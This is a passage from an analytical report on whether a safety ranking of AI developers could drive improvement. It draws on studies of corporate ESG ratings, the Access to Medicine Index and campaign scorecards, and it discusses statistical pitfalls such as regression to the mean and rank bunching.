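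### From students to chief executives

A student can respond to a bad rank by concentrating for another three minutes, but a developer might have to delay a product or hire a research team, and would then wait months for the next edition of the index to show any result. A company can also dispute the reviewers' judgment or say that the index measures the wrong things, while a student can't dispute a count of words found in a grid. Laboratory subjects also have little chance to refuse. Barankay's crowd-sourcing workers could leave, and some did. Four of the nine developers took the milder step of not returning the Future of Life Institute's survey.

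The students' motive may not carry over to companies either. Gill and colleagues told some students their rank in private and announced other students' ranks to the whole group, but found no significant difference in how the two sets of students responded. They conclude that the students cared about how they saw themselves and little about what the others in the room thought. A company has no self-esteem to protect, so a league table has to work through the opinion of outsiders or the pride of the people in charge. Gill and colleagues leave to future research whether people respond in the same way when their organisation is ranked.

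Pride could matter a good deal among the people who run AI developers. Garcia and colleagues report that rivalry grows with similarity, personal closeness and a shared history. College basketball players felt more rivalry when the two teams were alike in location, record and academic quality, and the teams' history predicted the strength of the rivalry better than their latest game did. Triathletes who compared themselves with someone they had a close or emotional tie to finished faster than those who made more general comparisons. Several leading AI developers share this kind of history. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which Elon Musk of xAI helped found.

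The claim that chief executives with such ties would compete harder over a safety ranking is an inference, since none of these experiments had executives as subjects. The effect also depends on whether the person cares about the activity. Garcia and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps losing at chess to a close friend and may come to care less about chess. An executive who keeps losing to a former colleague on safety could likewise decide that the table is worthless and try to beat him on capability instead.

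## Large samples: which rated firms change

Companies usually have to spend money to earn a better grade, unlike students doing word searches. Researchers have tracked what hundreds of companies did after an outside rater began grading them. The results give little support to the claim that ratings mainly influence firms in the middle. In the best-known study, the firms with the worst ratings improved most, and in another, highly rated firms did less than before.

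### What poorly rated firms did

KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' social and environmental records for investors. It mainly covered the large American companies in the S&P 500 until 2001, when it began rating the thousand largest listed companies. In 2003 it added the next two thousand. The new firms did not choose to be rated, and KLD did not pick them for their environmental record. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) therefore treated the expansion as a natural experiment, in which outside events sort firms into groups much as a randomised trial would.

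*Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007), the working paper that preceded the article, covers 653 small and medium-sized listed companies from 1999 to 2004. KLD looked for seven kinds of environmental strength, such as recycling, and seven kinds of concern, such as hazardous waste. Chatterji and Toffel called a firm's first rating poor if it contained at least one concern and no strengths. They compared the change in the firm's toxic emissions with the change at firms KLD never rated. New technology or rules that cut emissions everywhere would affect both groups, so the comparison removes their effect.

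Poorly rated firms' emissions fell to about 47% below what the unrated firms' trend would predict (a difference of 0.64 on a logarithmic scale). The difference is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, because some firms emit far more than others. Poorly rated firms also received penalties for breaking federal environmental laws at 57% of the rate that the unrated firms' record would predict. Penalties are a useful check because regulators impose them, whereas companies report their own emissions. On both measures, poorly rated firms improved more than firms with mixed or good ratings.

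Nearly all of this improvement came from firms that could improve cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel compared wasteful firms, which released more toxic chemicals per dollar of revenue than was typical in their industry, with efficient ones. Among wasteful firms, a poor rating was associated with a fall in emissions of about 52% relative to those without a rating. Efficient firms showed no detectable response, whatever their rating. A wasteful firm can often make progress with simple housekeeping. One chemicals company sent its supervisors round every four hours to look for leaks. A firm that has already taken such steps may need expensive new equipment to improve further.

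By analogy, a low-scoring AI developer might publish a whistleblower policy, but these results give no reason to expect it to delay a model.

KLD's ratings also had readers who could hurt a company. Fifteen of the world's 25 largest institutional money managers used its research. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006, the pension fund manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's stock. A safety index without such readers might have a much smaller effect.

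Chatterji and Toffel acknowledge that they can't be sure the firms were responding to KLD rather than to other pressures at the time, and that they don't know whether the improvements lasted beyond 2004. The earlier research they review is mixed. In Indonesia, a government disclosure programme also led the worst-rated factories to cut water pollution the most. But American law schools that ranked badly then attracted weaker applicants and had more trouble raising money, so they declined further. An analysis of laws that force organisations to publish information found that few of the laws had changed behaviour as intended.

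### When rivals have ratings too

A firm's response may also depend on how many of its rivals the rater covers. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, tested this with KLD's ratings and the emissions of 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. They counted two firms as peers if their official filings described their products in similar words. On average, KLD rated about a quarter of a firm's peers.

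For each extra percentage point of peers with a rating, a firm's emissions the next year were about 6.6% lower. The drop was roughly 15% for poorly rated firms and 9% for other rated firms, with no clear effect on unrated ones. The direction of the effect is more believable than these percentages, which are too large to take literally. At 6.6% a point, ten more points would cut a firm's emissions in half. The logarithmic scale may partly explain the large figures, because a small polluter that goes from 1,000 pounds to none counts as having cut its emissions a thousandfold.

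The response also depended on the industry:

| Firm's own rating | More competitive industry | Less competitive industry | More regulated industry | Less regulated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Lower emissions | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change |
| Neutral, mixed or good | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| None | No clear change | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change |

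*What happened to a firm's emissions as KLD rated more of its peers, according to Sharkey and Bromley.*

Poorly rated firms responded to rated peers only where competition was strong or regulators were watching closely. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that competition could matter because customers and investors can more easily abandon a poorly rated firm when they have alternatives. They measure competition by how widely sales are spread across an industry, so one with a few dominant sellers counts as less competitive. The AI industry might well count as less competitive by this measure, although its customers can often switch models fairly easily. If a low-scoring developer faces neither customers who would leave over safety nor a strict regulator, this study gives little reason to expect its rivals' scores to change its behavior.

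Unrated firms responded to rated peers only in heavily regulated industries, so a league table and regulation may work better together than either does alone.

Sharkey and Bromley also come close to testing the last step, in which rivals respond to one another's improvements. A firm's emissions were lower when its peers' emissions had fallen on average. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but so could shared technology or new rules. Controlling for peers' emissions changes hardly altered the estimated effect of having rated peers, so firms copying their peers' cuts can't fully explain that effect. Firms may also have paid more attention to a rating when more of their peers were rated.

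The institute can make little use of this effect, because its index already covers most of the rivals a leading developer would worry about.

### When a good rating makes a firm do less

Ratings can also make the best performers worse. In *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (*Administrative Science Quarterly*), Lewis and Carlos (2022) studied KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, focusing on philanthropy rather than pollution. KLD rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity. One of KLD's founders hoped this would lead companies that missed the threshold to give more.

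Lewis and Carlos report that the generous companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5%, while the others did not respond to the rating (*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). So the rating seems to have reduced total giving, which it was meant to encourage.

Lewis and Carlos propose two reasons. Most investors at the time thought a company's job was to make money for its shareholders, so a public label for generosity could look like an admission of waste. Carlos told Allen, in *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing*, that the idea of a broader obligation to society "was less accepted then". Managers may also have disliked the extra attention. Financial analysts and large investors did later penalise companies with favourable social ratings, though they reacted more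 slowly than the companies did.

Complacency could also explain part of the cut. A company that gave 2.5% and then learned that 1.5% was enough might see no point in giving the rest. Complacent companies would have settled just above that threshold, whereas companies trying to lose the label would have dropped below it. We can't tell from the average of about 1.5% which happened.

The two explanations have different implications for a leading AI developer. A complacent leader stops improving because it is far enough ahead, as in the contest models, so a stronger rival or a higher standard could lead it to improve again. But if investors take a high safety score as a sign of slow product development, ranking first hurts the company, and raising the standard makes a high score look even worse to them. Such a company might be fairly comfortable with a C+, because the grade wouldn't suggest that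 it spends too much on safety.

This may change as public values change. Carlos suggested to Allen that ratings can start a debate that changes behaviour a couple of decades later, which may be longer than AI developers have.

### Just above the line

Firms just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise much alike, so comparing them is a good way to study the effect of status. *The risk of being ranked* (Lewis and Carlos, 2023) compared companies that barely made the first list of the 100 Best Corporate Citizens with companies that barely missed it. The magazine behind the list had evaluated many more companies than it named, and the sample contained 513 of them. The companies that just made the list lost 1.3% of their market value on the day of the announcement relative to those that just missed it, according to BYU Marriott's *Not making a top 100 corporate ranking is better than just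 making*.

St. Clair repeated the comparison at the bottom of the Fortune 500 and found lower evaluations there too, from both investors and other companies in the industry. Perhaps the company in 100th place looks bad because it is visibly last, while the one in 101st place doesn't appear at all. The FLI Index wouldn't create this disadvantage, because it prints every company's grade. Neither study measured what the companies did next, so they show how outsiders judge companies near a cut-off, not whether companies work to cross it.

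### How much support the middle has

None of these studies separates the top, the middle and the bottom. Both emissions studies put firms with good, mixed and neutral ratings in one group and compare them with poorly rated firms. A neutral rating means KLD recorded neither strengths nor concerns, and in 2004 about three-quarters of the rated firms in Sharkey and Bromley's sample had one. The combined group therefore consists largely of firms one could reasonably call the middle.

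The two studies differ on this group. Chatterji and Toffel found no sign that its members cut emissions more than comparable unrated firms did. Sharkey and Bromley found that they did, and by at least as wide a margin as poorly rated firms. Chicago Booth, summarizing Sharkey and Bromley's work, concludes that any rating prompted companies to respond. The difference may come from how the studies handle time. Chatterji and Toffel allow each year its own effect on emissions, while Sharkey and Bromley assume a steady trend, so they could be attributing to the ratings a fall that had another cause.

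In Chatterji and Toffel's results, firms in the middle responded less than those at the bottom, and in Sharkey and Bromley's, almost all firms responded. Neither result fits the claim that the middle responds most, though neither study tested that claim directly.

The claim may be defensible because the sociological idea behind it concerns firms of middling *status*, and such firms can have terrible environmental records. Chatterji and Toffel's sample left out the very large firms of the S&P 500, so the poorly rated firms that improved may have had middling status. On this reading, an AI developer's standing in the industry would matter more than its place in the safety table. A less established developer might respond to a low safety score that a famous one might feel secure enough to ignore.

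### Regression to the mean

Firms at the top and bottom of a table can also seem to respond when they haven't changed. A score partly reflects luck, such as which reviewers graded the company or whether a scandal broke just before the deadline for evidence. A company with a very low score has probably had some bad luck, which is unlikely to be as bad next time, so its score will tend to rise towards the average. Very high scores tend to fall for the same reason, an effect known as regression to the mean.

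If two editions have the same average and spread, the best guess for a firm that hasn't changed is

new distance from average = r × old distance from average

where r is the correlation between the editions, which is 1 if every firm keeps its position exactly and 0 if the old scores say nothing about the new ones. With r = 0.8, a firm one standard deviation below average can expect to be only 0.8 below it next time. It gains 0.2 with no change in conduct, and a firm one standard deviation above average loses 0.2.

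So a table can appear to have shamed low-rated firms into improving and made high-rated ones complacent when it has done neither. This matters for the KLD studies, which report roughly these patterns. Chatterji and Toffel partly guard against this error by measuring emissions rather than scores. But KLD rated some firms poorly because of their emissions, so an unusually dirty year could still have led to both a poor rating and a later improvement. Chatterji and Toffel did check that emissions in all groups moved in parallel before the ratings began, but only from 1999 to 2000. Lewis and Carlos found that the generous companies had given more than the others for many years, so one unusually generous year is unlikely to explain their later cut in giving.

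A table of nine developers offers fewer ways to check whether a gain is due to luck, because it has no comparable group of unrated developers and nine firms are too few to estimate r well. If the nine firms' scores in two editions have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. A firm one standard deviation below average could therefore expect to gain between 0.04 and 0.7 standard deviations by luck alone.

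### Bunching

Ranks can mislead in the opposite direction, because in most long tables scores bunch near the average, where a small change in score moves a firm the most places.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and r is 0.8:

| Old score | Expected new score with no change in conduct | Places gained by scoring 2 points more, with 100 rivals | The same, with 8 rivals |
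|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 42 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 58 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 70 | 66 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A reader who looks only at scores will see movement at the ends of this table, while one who looks only at ranks will see it in the middle. Both patterns could appear without any firm changing what it does, so rank changes are weak evidence for the claim about the middle, even in a table that has run as long as the one for drug companies. Better evidence would be a measure such as pounds of emissions, which researchers can collect separately from the score.

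Bunching may also give firms in the middle a real reason to try harder. If two more points would move one firm up eight places and another up only one, the first gains much more from the same improvement, provided it cares about rank. This may be the best argument for expecting firms in the middle of a long table to respond. With only eight rivals, however, two more points would move even a firm in the middle up less than one place on average.

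### The middle of nine

Only three of the nine companies in the July 2026 FLI Index were in the middle group. One bordered the leading group and another the failing group, so only the fifth-placed company had middle companies on both sides. If a ranking influenced only the middle third, it would influence at most three developers, or two if one of them ignored it.

Having so few firms also makes the claim hard to test. If a ranking has no effect and every developer is equally likely to be among the three that improve most between two editions, at least two of those three will come from the middle about 23% of the time. All three will come from the middle once in 84 times, so a single pair of editions could be serious evidence for the claim only if all three did.

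## A long-run case: twenty drug companies ranked since 2008

The Access to Medicine Index ranks twenty of the world's largest pharmaceutical companies on what they do to get medicines to people in low- and middle-income countries. It first came out in 2008 and reached its tenth edition in November 2026, so it is probably the fullest record of a short league table meant to start a race to the top. Most of the companies withheld their data at first, but all were cooperating within four years. Their policies also improved, though the companies changed least where change would have cost them most. There is little evidence that these improvements got more medicine to patients.

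Wim Leereveld, who founded the index, had noticed during decades in drug marketing that drug companies constantly compare themselves with one another. He thought a ranking would make better use of this habit than the naming and shaming that campaigners preferred. His Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, gives each company a score from 0 to 5. *Corporate accountability in global health governance* (Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy, 2024) reports that the 2022 edition used 31 indicators. Indicators of product delivery, such as pricing and licensing, made up 55% of the score, research and development 30%, and governance 15%.

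### How the companies came to cooperate

In 2008, only 8 of the 20 companies gave data to the foundation. In 2010, 19 of the 20 research-based companies did, and all 20 responded in 2012, 2014 and 2016.

Part of this rise comes from a change in which companies were ranked. The first edition mixed research-based companies with makers of generic drugs. The second ranked seven generic makers separately, and only three of them replied. The foundation then dropped generic makers because their business was too different to compare, so the group least willing to answer no longer lowered the response rate. Even so, the increase from 8 of 20 companies to 22 of 27 within two years is large.

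Investor support probably doesn't explain the companies' cooperation by itself. Ten institutional investors, managing about €900 billion, endorsed the index when it first came out, but twelve companies still withheld their data. The list of supporters has since grown to 147 investors with more than $22 trillion, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), but most of that growth came after the companies had started to cooperate.

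Asking the companies what they thought of the method was not enough either. Innovest's *Access to Medicine Index Industry & Stakeholder Review* (2007) describes three rounds of consultation before the first ranking, one of them devoted to the industry's views.

Several things changed between the first two editions. The industry's international federation got a seat on a new committee that reviewed the method. The Gates Foundation, which had earlier turned Leereveld down because it found his idea too critical of the industry, became a major funder. The companies had also seen themselves in a published ranking. In the 2010 edition, Gilead Sciences rose from 15th place to 4th, largely by disclosing more, so any company could see that withholding information might lower its rank. Because all these changes came within two years, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

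A ranking can also affect a company whose chief executive doesn't care about it. Damiano de Felice, who worked on strategy at the foundation, argued that the index strengthens employees who already want their company to do more, because a poor rank draws attention to their issue.

By 2014, ten of the twenty companies mentioned the index in their annual sustainability reports, up from four in 2008. The companies still advertise good results, including places below first. On the day the latest ranking appeared, Novartis (2026) announced that it had come first, and Boehringer Ingelheim's *Sustained Health Equity Progress Lifts Boehringer To Rank 6th* (2026) reported a climb from 13th place in 2022 to 8th and then 6th. The contest model in which every place brings some status fits these announcements much better than the raffle in which only first place is worth anything.

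### Who moved

The average company moved 3.1 places in the 2010 edition, 3.0 in 2012, and 2.2 in both 2014 and 2016. The published ranks for the two latest editions give averages of 2.0 and 1.9. If the foundation drew lots, a company in a field of n would move

(n² − 1) / (3n)

places on average, which is 6.65 for twenty companies. So the order was fairly stable from the start and has become more so. Changes to the method probably don't explain most of the early movement. The foundation revised its method far more heavily for 2010 than for 2012, yet companies moved almost as much the second time.

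Some companies moved a long way in the early rankings. In 2012, Merck KGaA rose from 17th to 8th, partly through disclosure and partly through better research and pricing. A secretive company can gain a lot by disclosing more, but it can only do so once. AstraZeneca fell from 7th to 16th, mainly because it had advanced little while most of the others had improved. By 2022, AstraZeneca had risen to 3rd, while Gilead had dropped back to 14th.

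The more recent results show how far rank and score can diverge:

| Company | 2022 rank (score) | 2024 rank | 2026 rank (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | 4 (3.87) | 1 | 1 (3.86) |
| GSK | 1 (4.06) | 2 | 2 (3.73) |
| AstraZeneca | 3 (3.93) | joint 5 | 3 (3.28) |
| Bayer | 9 (3.36) | 10 | 5 (3.15) |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 13 (2.93) | 8 | joint 6 (3.11) |
| Roche | 10 (3.23) | 11 | joint 6 (3.11) |
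| Johnson & Johnson | 2 (4.03) | joint 5 | 13 (2.26) |
| AbbVie | 19 (1.84) | 20 | 20 (1.29) |

*Selected companies. The 2022 results are from Milsom and colleagues, the others from the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking*.*

Bayer and Roche each climbed four places between 2022 and 2026 while their scores fell. Nineteen of the 20 companies scored lower in 2026 than in 2022, and only Boehringer Ingelheim scored higher. The average dropped from 3.08 to 2.59, which the ranks alone don't show. The drop doesn't prove that companies did less, because the foundation adjusts its method for each edition.

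GSK came first in all eight editions from 2008 to 2022. Novartis, which came fourth in 2022, passed it in 2024 with a score of 3.78, which was 0.06 higher than GSK's. The Medicine Maker's *Analyzing Access* (2024) points out that both companies had scored higher in 2022.

Having the same leader for fourteen years doesn't seem to have harmed the index. Participation and press attention both rose while GSK was winning every time, which is some evidence against the worry that a table with a permanent leader stops being news. It is harder to tell whether GSK slackened, because the method kept changing and the top score showed no consistent trend. It was 4.5 in 2008, 3.29 in 2014 and 4.23 in the edition before 2022. By 2022 GSK led Johnson & Johnson by only 0.03, so its position was hardly secure. GSK has not yet improved much since losing first place. Its score rose by 0.01 in the next edition,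 though two years is a short time in drug development.

In 2026, the eleven companies in 3rd to 13th place had moved 2.9 places on average since 2024, while the bottom seven had moved 0.7 and the top two hadn't moved at all. This pattern could come from bunched scores, so it doesn't show that rankings mainly influence firms in the middle. The companies in 3rd to 8th place were all within 0.32 points of each other. Another 0.2 points would have taken Roche from joint 6th to 3rd, but the same gain would have left AbbVie last.

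Scores are a better test, and they show no sign that companies in the middle tried harder than the others. Between 2022 and 2026, the six companies that started at the top lost an average of 0.72 points, while the eight in the middle and the six at the bottom each lost an average of 0.38. Regression to the mean could explain some of the larger fall at the top, and Johnson & Johnson alone accounts for two-fifths of that fall.

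Johnson & Johnson fell from 2nd place to 13th in four years, probably partly because it stopped developing vaccines and infectious disease treatments. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Corporate efforts to expand access to medicine stumble* (2024) reports that the company left both areas in 2023 after double-digit revenue losses. Any incentive its high rank gave it to stay was too weak to prevent this.

### More plans, fewer projects

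In 2018, fewer than a fifth of the companies' late-stage drug projects had an access plan, which sets out how the product will reach people in poorer countries. By 2026, 69% did, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2026), and all twenty companies had made access part of their corporate strategy. *20 years of the Index*, a review the foundation published with the tenth edition, describes a shift from isolated charity to something closer to ordinary business planning.

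Of the access plans for projects on non-communicable diseases, such as diabetes, 43% deal only with registering the product, mostly in upper-middle-income countries. Registration makes it legal to sell a drug in a country, but patients may still be unable to afford it.

More expensive kinds of progress have stalled or gone backwards. One example is voluntary licensing, in which a company lets generic makers produce a drug that is still under patent, so that its price falls. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that the companies issued two new licences in the period covered by the 2024 edition, down from six in the previous one. They also added only 93 research projects on diseases that matter most to low-income countries, such as malaria and tuberculosis, down from 151. *Some progress, but Big Pharma not moving fast enough to deliver access* (Green, 2024) reports the foundation's view that companies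 were moving too slowly.

Two years later, the Czech television report *Velké farmaceutické společnosti ztrácejí ze zřetele nejchudší pacienty světa* (ČT24) quoted the new edition as finding that the industry's performance "stagnates". Projects on neglected tropical diseases such as dengue had fallen to a third of their 2018 peak.

The ranking had not become less prominent, but the conditions around it had changed. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that public pressure over vaccines and patents faded after the Covid-19 emergency, and ČT24 also cites cuts in foreign aid, trade pressure from the United States and the profits from obesity drugs. A league table may be able to add to outside pressure but not replace it. Without the index, research on neglected diseases might have shrunk even faster. The index covers nearly all the largest companies, so there is no similar unranked group to compare them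 with, unlike in the studies of environmental ratings.

### Did patients get more medicine?

The foundation's supporters and critics agree more than they might seem to, because they have mostly asked different questions.

In 2016, the consultancy Technopolis evaluated whether the index had influenced the companies. It interviewed people from ranked and unranked companies and other organisations, and studied five ranked companies in depth. According to the Access to Medicine Foundation's summary of the results, *How the Access to Medicine Index inspires stronger action by pharma companies* (2016), the index's clearest effect was to help companies learn what rivals were doing and what they might do themselves. In several companies, senior managers seemed to want to improve their rank or keep a high one, and an unexpectedly low rank had sometimes been a "wake-up call". Social pressure looked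 more promising as a way to influence companies than pressure from investors or governments.

The companies insisted that they wanted to do better in absolute terms, not just relative to others. They would probably have said so anyway, since few executives would admit to helping the poor in order to rank higher. But if learning was the main effect, status competition explains less of the improvement, and a guide to good practice without ranks might have achieved much of it. The evaluators also found it particularly hard to separate the effect of the index from other influences on drug companies.

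Milsom and colleagues, writing for the United Nations University in October 2024, found that nobody had evaluated whether the index improves access to medicines, and that it contains no direct measure of access, such as what people pay. They also consider its standards low. A company could get the top mark for licensing by issuing a single licence, and some credit for access plans by covering a single country. The foundation tended to change or remove indicators on which many companies scored badly, but apparently not those on which many scored well. Most of the data came from the companies, and the foundation doesn't publish the raw figures, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

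Their most serious charge is that the index may amount to "whitewashing". If it makes companies look responsible, governments may feel less need to regulate them. This is plausible, but Milsom and colleagues offer no case in which the index led a government to regulate less. The foundation declined their invitation to comment on the analysis.

In the same month, the foundation received a more favourable-sounding report that it had commissioned, Open Consultants' *Access to Medicine Foundation Independent Evaluation* (2024). It announced the report under the title *Independent report reveals Foundation's influence and impact in global health* (2024). The report was meant to assess how well the foundation guides and encourages companies, which is again a question about companies more than patients. In the foundation's own 2026 findings, most companies with business models designed for underserved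 patients report reaching more people, but the foundation says they give too little detail about individual products for anyone to understand the impact.

The index very likely helped to change what companies write down and discuss at board level. Disappointingly, after ten editions, we still don't know whether it changed what a patient in Malawi can buy. The closest thing to a measure of affordability in Milsom and colleagues' account is the share of products with an "equitable pricing strategy", which rose from 33% in 2014 to 43% in 2018. Most of those strategies didn't fully meet the foundation's own criteria.

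### Why AI developers may respond less

Twenty companies is a small field, but it is more than twice as many as the nine AI developers in the FLI Index. If AI developers supplied data at the same rate as drug companies did in 2008, only three or four of the nine would do so.

The drug companies also shared a reputation problem. Campaigners accused the whole industry of pricing poor people out of treatment, and scandals over drug safety and marketing had damaged its image further. Several companies had started access programmes before the index existed, partly to improve their image and raise staff morale. The index let them get credit for work they already had reason to do. AI developers face a more divided audience, since some of the people whose opinion matters to them want more caution and others want the next model sooner.

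The most important difference is that most drug companies can improve their rank at little cost. They rarely launch their products in low-income countries, so they give up little revenue by selling cheaply there, and doing so doesn't delay a new cancer drug in Europe or America. SWI swissinfo.ch cites research which found that voluntary licences can raise revenue by up to 17% for both the original company and the generic maker. Companies still resist them because they fear losing the high prices that patents allow.

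The companies have moved little on patents, the part of the index closest to the core of their business. Milsom and colleagues report that in 2022 only four of the twenty gave unreserved public support to the Doha Declaration, a 2001 statement by members of the World Trade Organization that patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health. For an AI developer, holding back a model to finish safety tests is more like giving up a patent than like writing an access plan.

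## Tables of few firms where almost everyone failed

When every company in a league table fails, the failure may be temporary or lasting. Campaigners have published at least four short tables in which every company, or nearly every one, failed at first. Greenpeace's Carting Away the Oceans scored about twenty American grocery chains on the fish they sell. Behind the Brands, from the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, scored ten food companies. The Social Media Safety Index scores social media platforms and is published by GLAAD, an American group that campaigns for LGBTQ people in the media. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group, scores large technology companies on how they treat users' rights and has a separate table for telecoms companies.

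The grocery chains went from mostly failing to mostly passing in ten years, and the food companies improved a good deal in three. The technology companies are still failing, and some have recently got worse. All four tables cover few firms, so the number of firms can't explain the difference. The cost of improving and the other pressure on the firms explain more of it.

| Table | Firms | Scale | Earlier scores | Latest scores |
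|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carting Away the Oceans | 20 to 25 grocery chains | Out of 100, with 40 to pass | 2008: all failed | 2018: 20 of 22 passed |
| Behind the Brands | 10 food companies | Seven themes, each out of 10 | 2013: 19% to 54% | 2016: 36% to 74% |
| Social Media Safety Index | 5 or 6 platforms | Out of 100 | 2024: 41 to 67, all but one with an F | 2026: 29 to 56, none passed |
| Ranking Digital Rights | 14 technology companies | Percentage | 2022: none passed | 2025: none above 50% |

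### Twenty grocery chains

In June 2008, all 20 chains in Greenpeace's table on seafood sustainability failed. Most cared about the price and quality of fish and gave little thought to sustainability, according to the table's tenth edition, *Carting Away the Oceans* (2018). Greenpeace scores each chain on its purchasing policy, its efforts to improve fishing, its labelling and the species it stocks. A score of 40 is a pass, and 70 earns a green rating.

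| Edition | Chains | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 20 | 0 |
| April 2010 | 20 | 10 |
| April 2011 | 20 | 15 |
| June 2015 | 25 | 20 |
| August 2018 | 22 | 20 |

Within six months, nine chains had dropped at least one species on Greenpeace's red list, such as shark or orange roughy. By 2012, Greenpeace reported that sales across the chains had fallen by 78% for shark, 75% for orange roughy and 50% for Chilean sea bass. These figures are better evidence than a rising score because they measure sales rather than policies, but they come from Greenpeace, which had an interest in showing that its campaign worked.

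Twenty chains passed in 2018, the same number as in 2015, when Planetsave reported that 80% of 25 chains passed. The pass rate rose to 91% only because the table had shrunk. Of the five chains that failed in 2015, Publix and Southeastern Grocers later passed for the first time, Save Mart failed again, and A&P and Roundy's disappeared from the table during a wave of mergers and bankruptcies. Wakefern, which had passed in 2015, came last in 2018. The chains did go from generally failing to generally passing, but nearly all of that change happened in the first three years.

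Low-ranked chains improved, as did the leaders. H-E-B was among the last three in 2009 and 2010 and stopped selling orange roughy soon afterwards. Meijer was in the bottom three in three consecutive editions but had climbed to tenth by 2018.

Safeway and Whole Foods earned the first green ratings a year after Tuna for Tomorrow, a blog hostile to the ranking, told the chains "You cannot win". Its post *Seafood Retailers*, from around 2011, gave the reason that no chain had ever scored above 65. The blog had a stronger objection, that the table measured only how closely a chain agreed with Greenpeace. *The Rankings Are In And Greenpeace Fails* repeated this with the example of fish that recognised schemes had certified, and Greenpeace does advise chains against selling some fish approved by the Marine Stewardship Council, a leading certifier. The blog also said that Greenpeace recognised no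 outside standard, but the 2018 edition judged each chain's stock against the recommendations of Seafood Watch, a guide from the Monterey Bay Aquarium. If both accounts are right, the criteria changed, and the scores of 2008 and 2018 are not strictly comparable.

Greenpeace also campaigned against individual chains. Trader Joe's agreed to reforms in early 2010 after one of these campaigns, and Costco agreed a year later to drop more than half of its red-list items. But ten chains had passed by April 2010, and Trader Joe's is the only target listed in Greenpeace's timeline before then. The other chains may have responded to the table, to the fear of becoming the next target, or to advice from other conservation groups. The effect of that fear is particularly hard to separate from the effect of the table, because a low-ranked chain is more likely to become a target.

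Trader Joe's fell from the top three in 2013 to 14th by 2018, when Whole Foods, which had posted its own seafood standards in 2008, was still first. Two chains are too few to establish that changes made under pressure fade sooner than voluntary ones, but it would not be surprising if they did.

Passing was also fairly cheap, because a supermarket sells thousands of products and loses little by dropping orange roughy. The chains did much worse on harder matters. In 2018, none of them had a comprehensive plan to phase out single-use plastics. That year Oxfam scored supermarkets on transparency and on how they treat workers, farmers and women in their supply chains. Greenpeace reports that all six American chains in that table failed outright, although general failure on fish had ended.

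### Ten food companies

Behind the Brands aimed to create a race to the top, according to Oxfam's *Walking the Talk*. Researchers used only public documents to score ten companies on land, women, small farmers, farm workers, climate, water and transparency. On every theme except transparency, four things each counted for a quarter of the marks: awareness of the issue, knowledge of the company's own supply chain, commitments, and demands on suppliers. A company could therefore earn most of the marks before anything changed on a farm. Oxfam's labels for each theme ranged from "very poor" for 0 or 1 to "good" for 8 or more, according to Just Food. Oxfam published the first scores in February 2013 and found that no company had a good overall score.

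All ten companies improved. IBTimes UK's *Global Food Giants Still Rely on Cheap Land and Labour* gives the first scores out of 70. Oxfam's *The Journey to Sustainable Food* (2016) gives the later scores as percentages, converted to points below.

| Company | February 2013 | April 2016 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nestlé | 38 | 48 | 10 |
| Unilever | 34 | 52 | 18 |
| Coca-Cola | 29 | 40 | 11 |
| Danone | 20 | 25 | 5 |
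| Kellogg | 16 | 37 | 21 |
| Associated British Foods | 13 | 25 | 12 |

*Selected companies, in their order at the start. The other four each gained at least 7 points.*

Kellogg and Unilever gained the most. Kellogg started joint eighth, while Unilever started second and overtook Nestlé after two years. Danone, which started in the middle, gained the least, and Manifest points out that it fell from sixth place to the bottom even though its score rose. We would expect the opposite if rankings mainly pushed companies in the middle to improve, though this evidence rests largely on one company. The gains probably didn't come from an easier test, because Oxfam revised the indicators every year to keep up with the industry's best practice.

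The scorecard covered seven themes, but Oxfam ran public campaigns on only three of them, so we can roughly separate the table's effect from the campaigns'. According to Oxfam's *Ten of the world's biggest food and beverage companies battle to improve* (2016), average scores on the campaign themes rose by 37 percentage points for land, 32 for climate and 24 for women. On water, which had no campaign, the average rose by 7 points, from 4.2 to 4.9 out of ten. Scores for the treatment of farm workers rose even less. If the table alone would have raised scores on the campaign themes by the same 7 points, it accounts for less than a quarter of their average gain.

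That estimate is probably somewhat too low. Land was the lowest-scoring theme at the start, so companies had more room to improve on it than on water. Governments were negotiating the Paris climate agreement at the time, which also put pressure on companies. Oxfam also chose its demands carefully. Tamir, who led the campaign's policy work, advises other campaigners to ask for something the company can deliver (Tamir 2017, in *Oxfam's Code for Corporate Campaigning*). A campaign on farm wages might have gained much less than the one on land.

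The companies also seem to have been responding to more than their scores, since they acted within months of Oxfam raising specific issues. If they had cared only about their rank, they could have waited for the next annual update. In February 2013 Oxfam singled out Nestlé, Mondelez and Mars over the treatment of women who grow cocoa, and all three made commitments between March and May. Oxfam published its report on the industry's emissions in May 2014, and Kellogg and General Mills announced climate measures that August.

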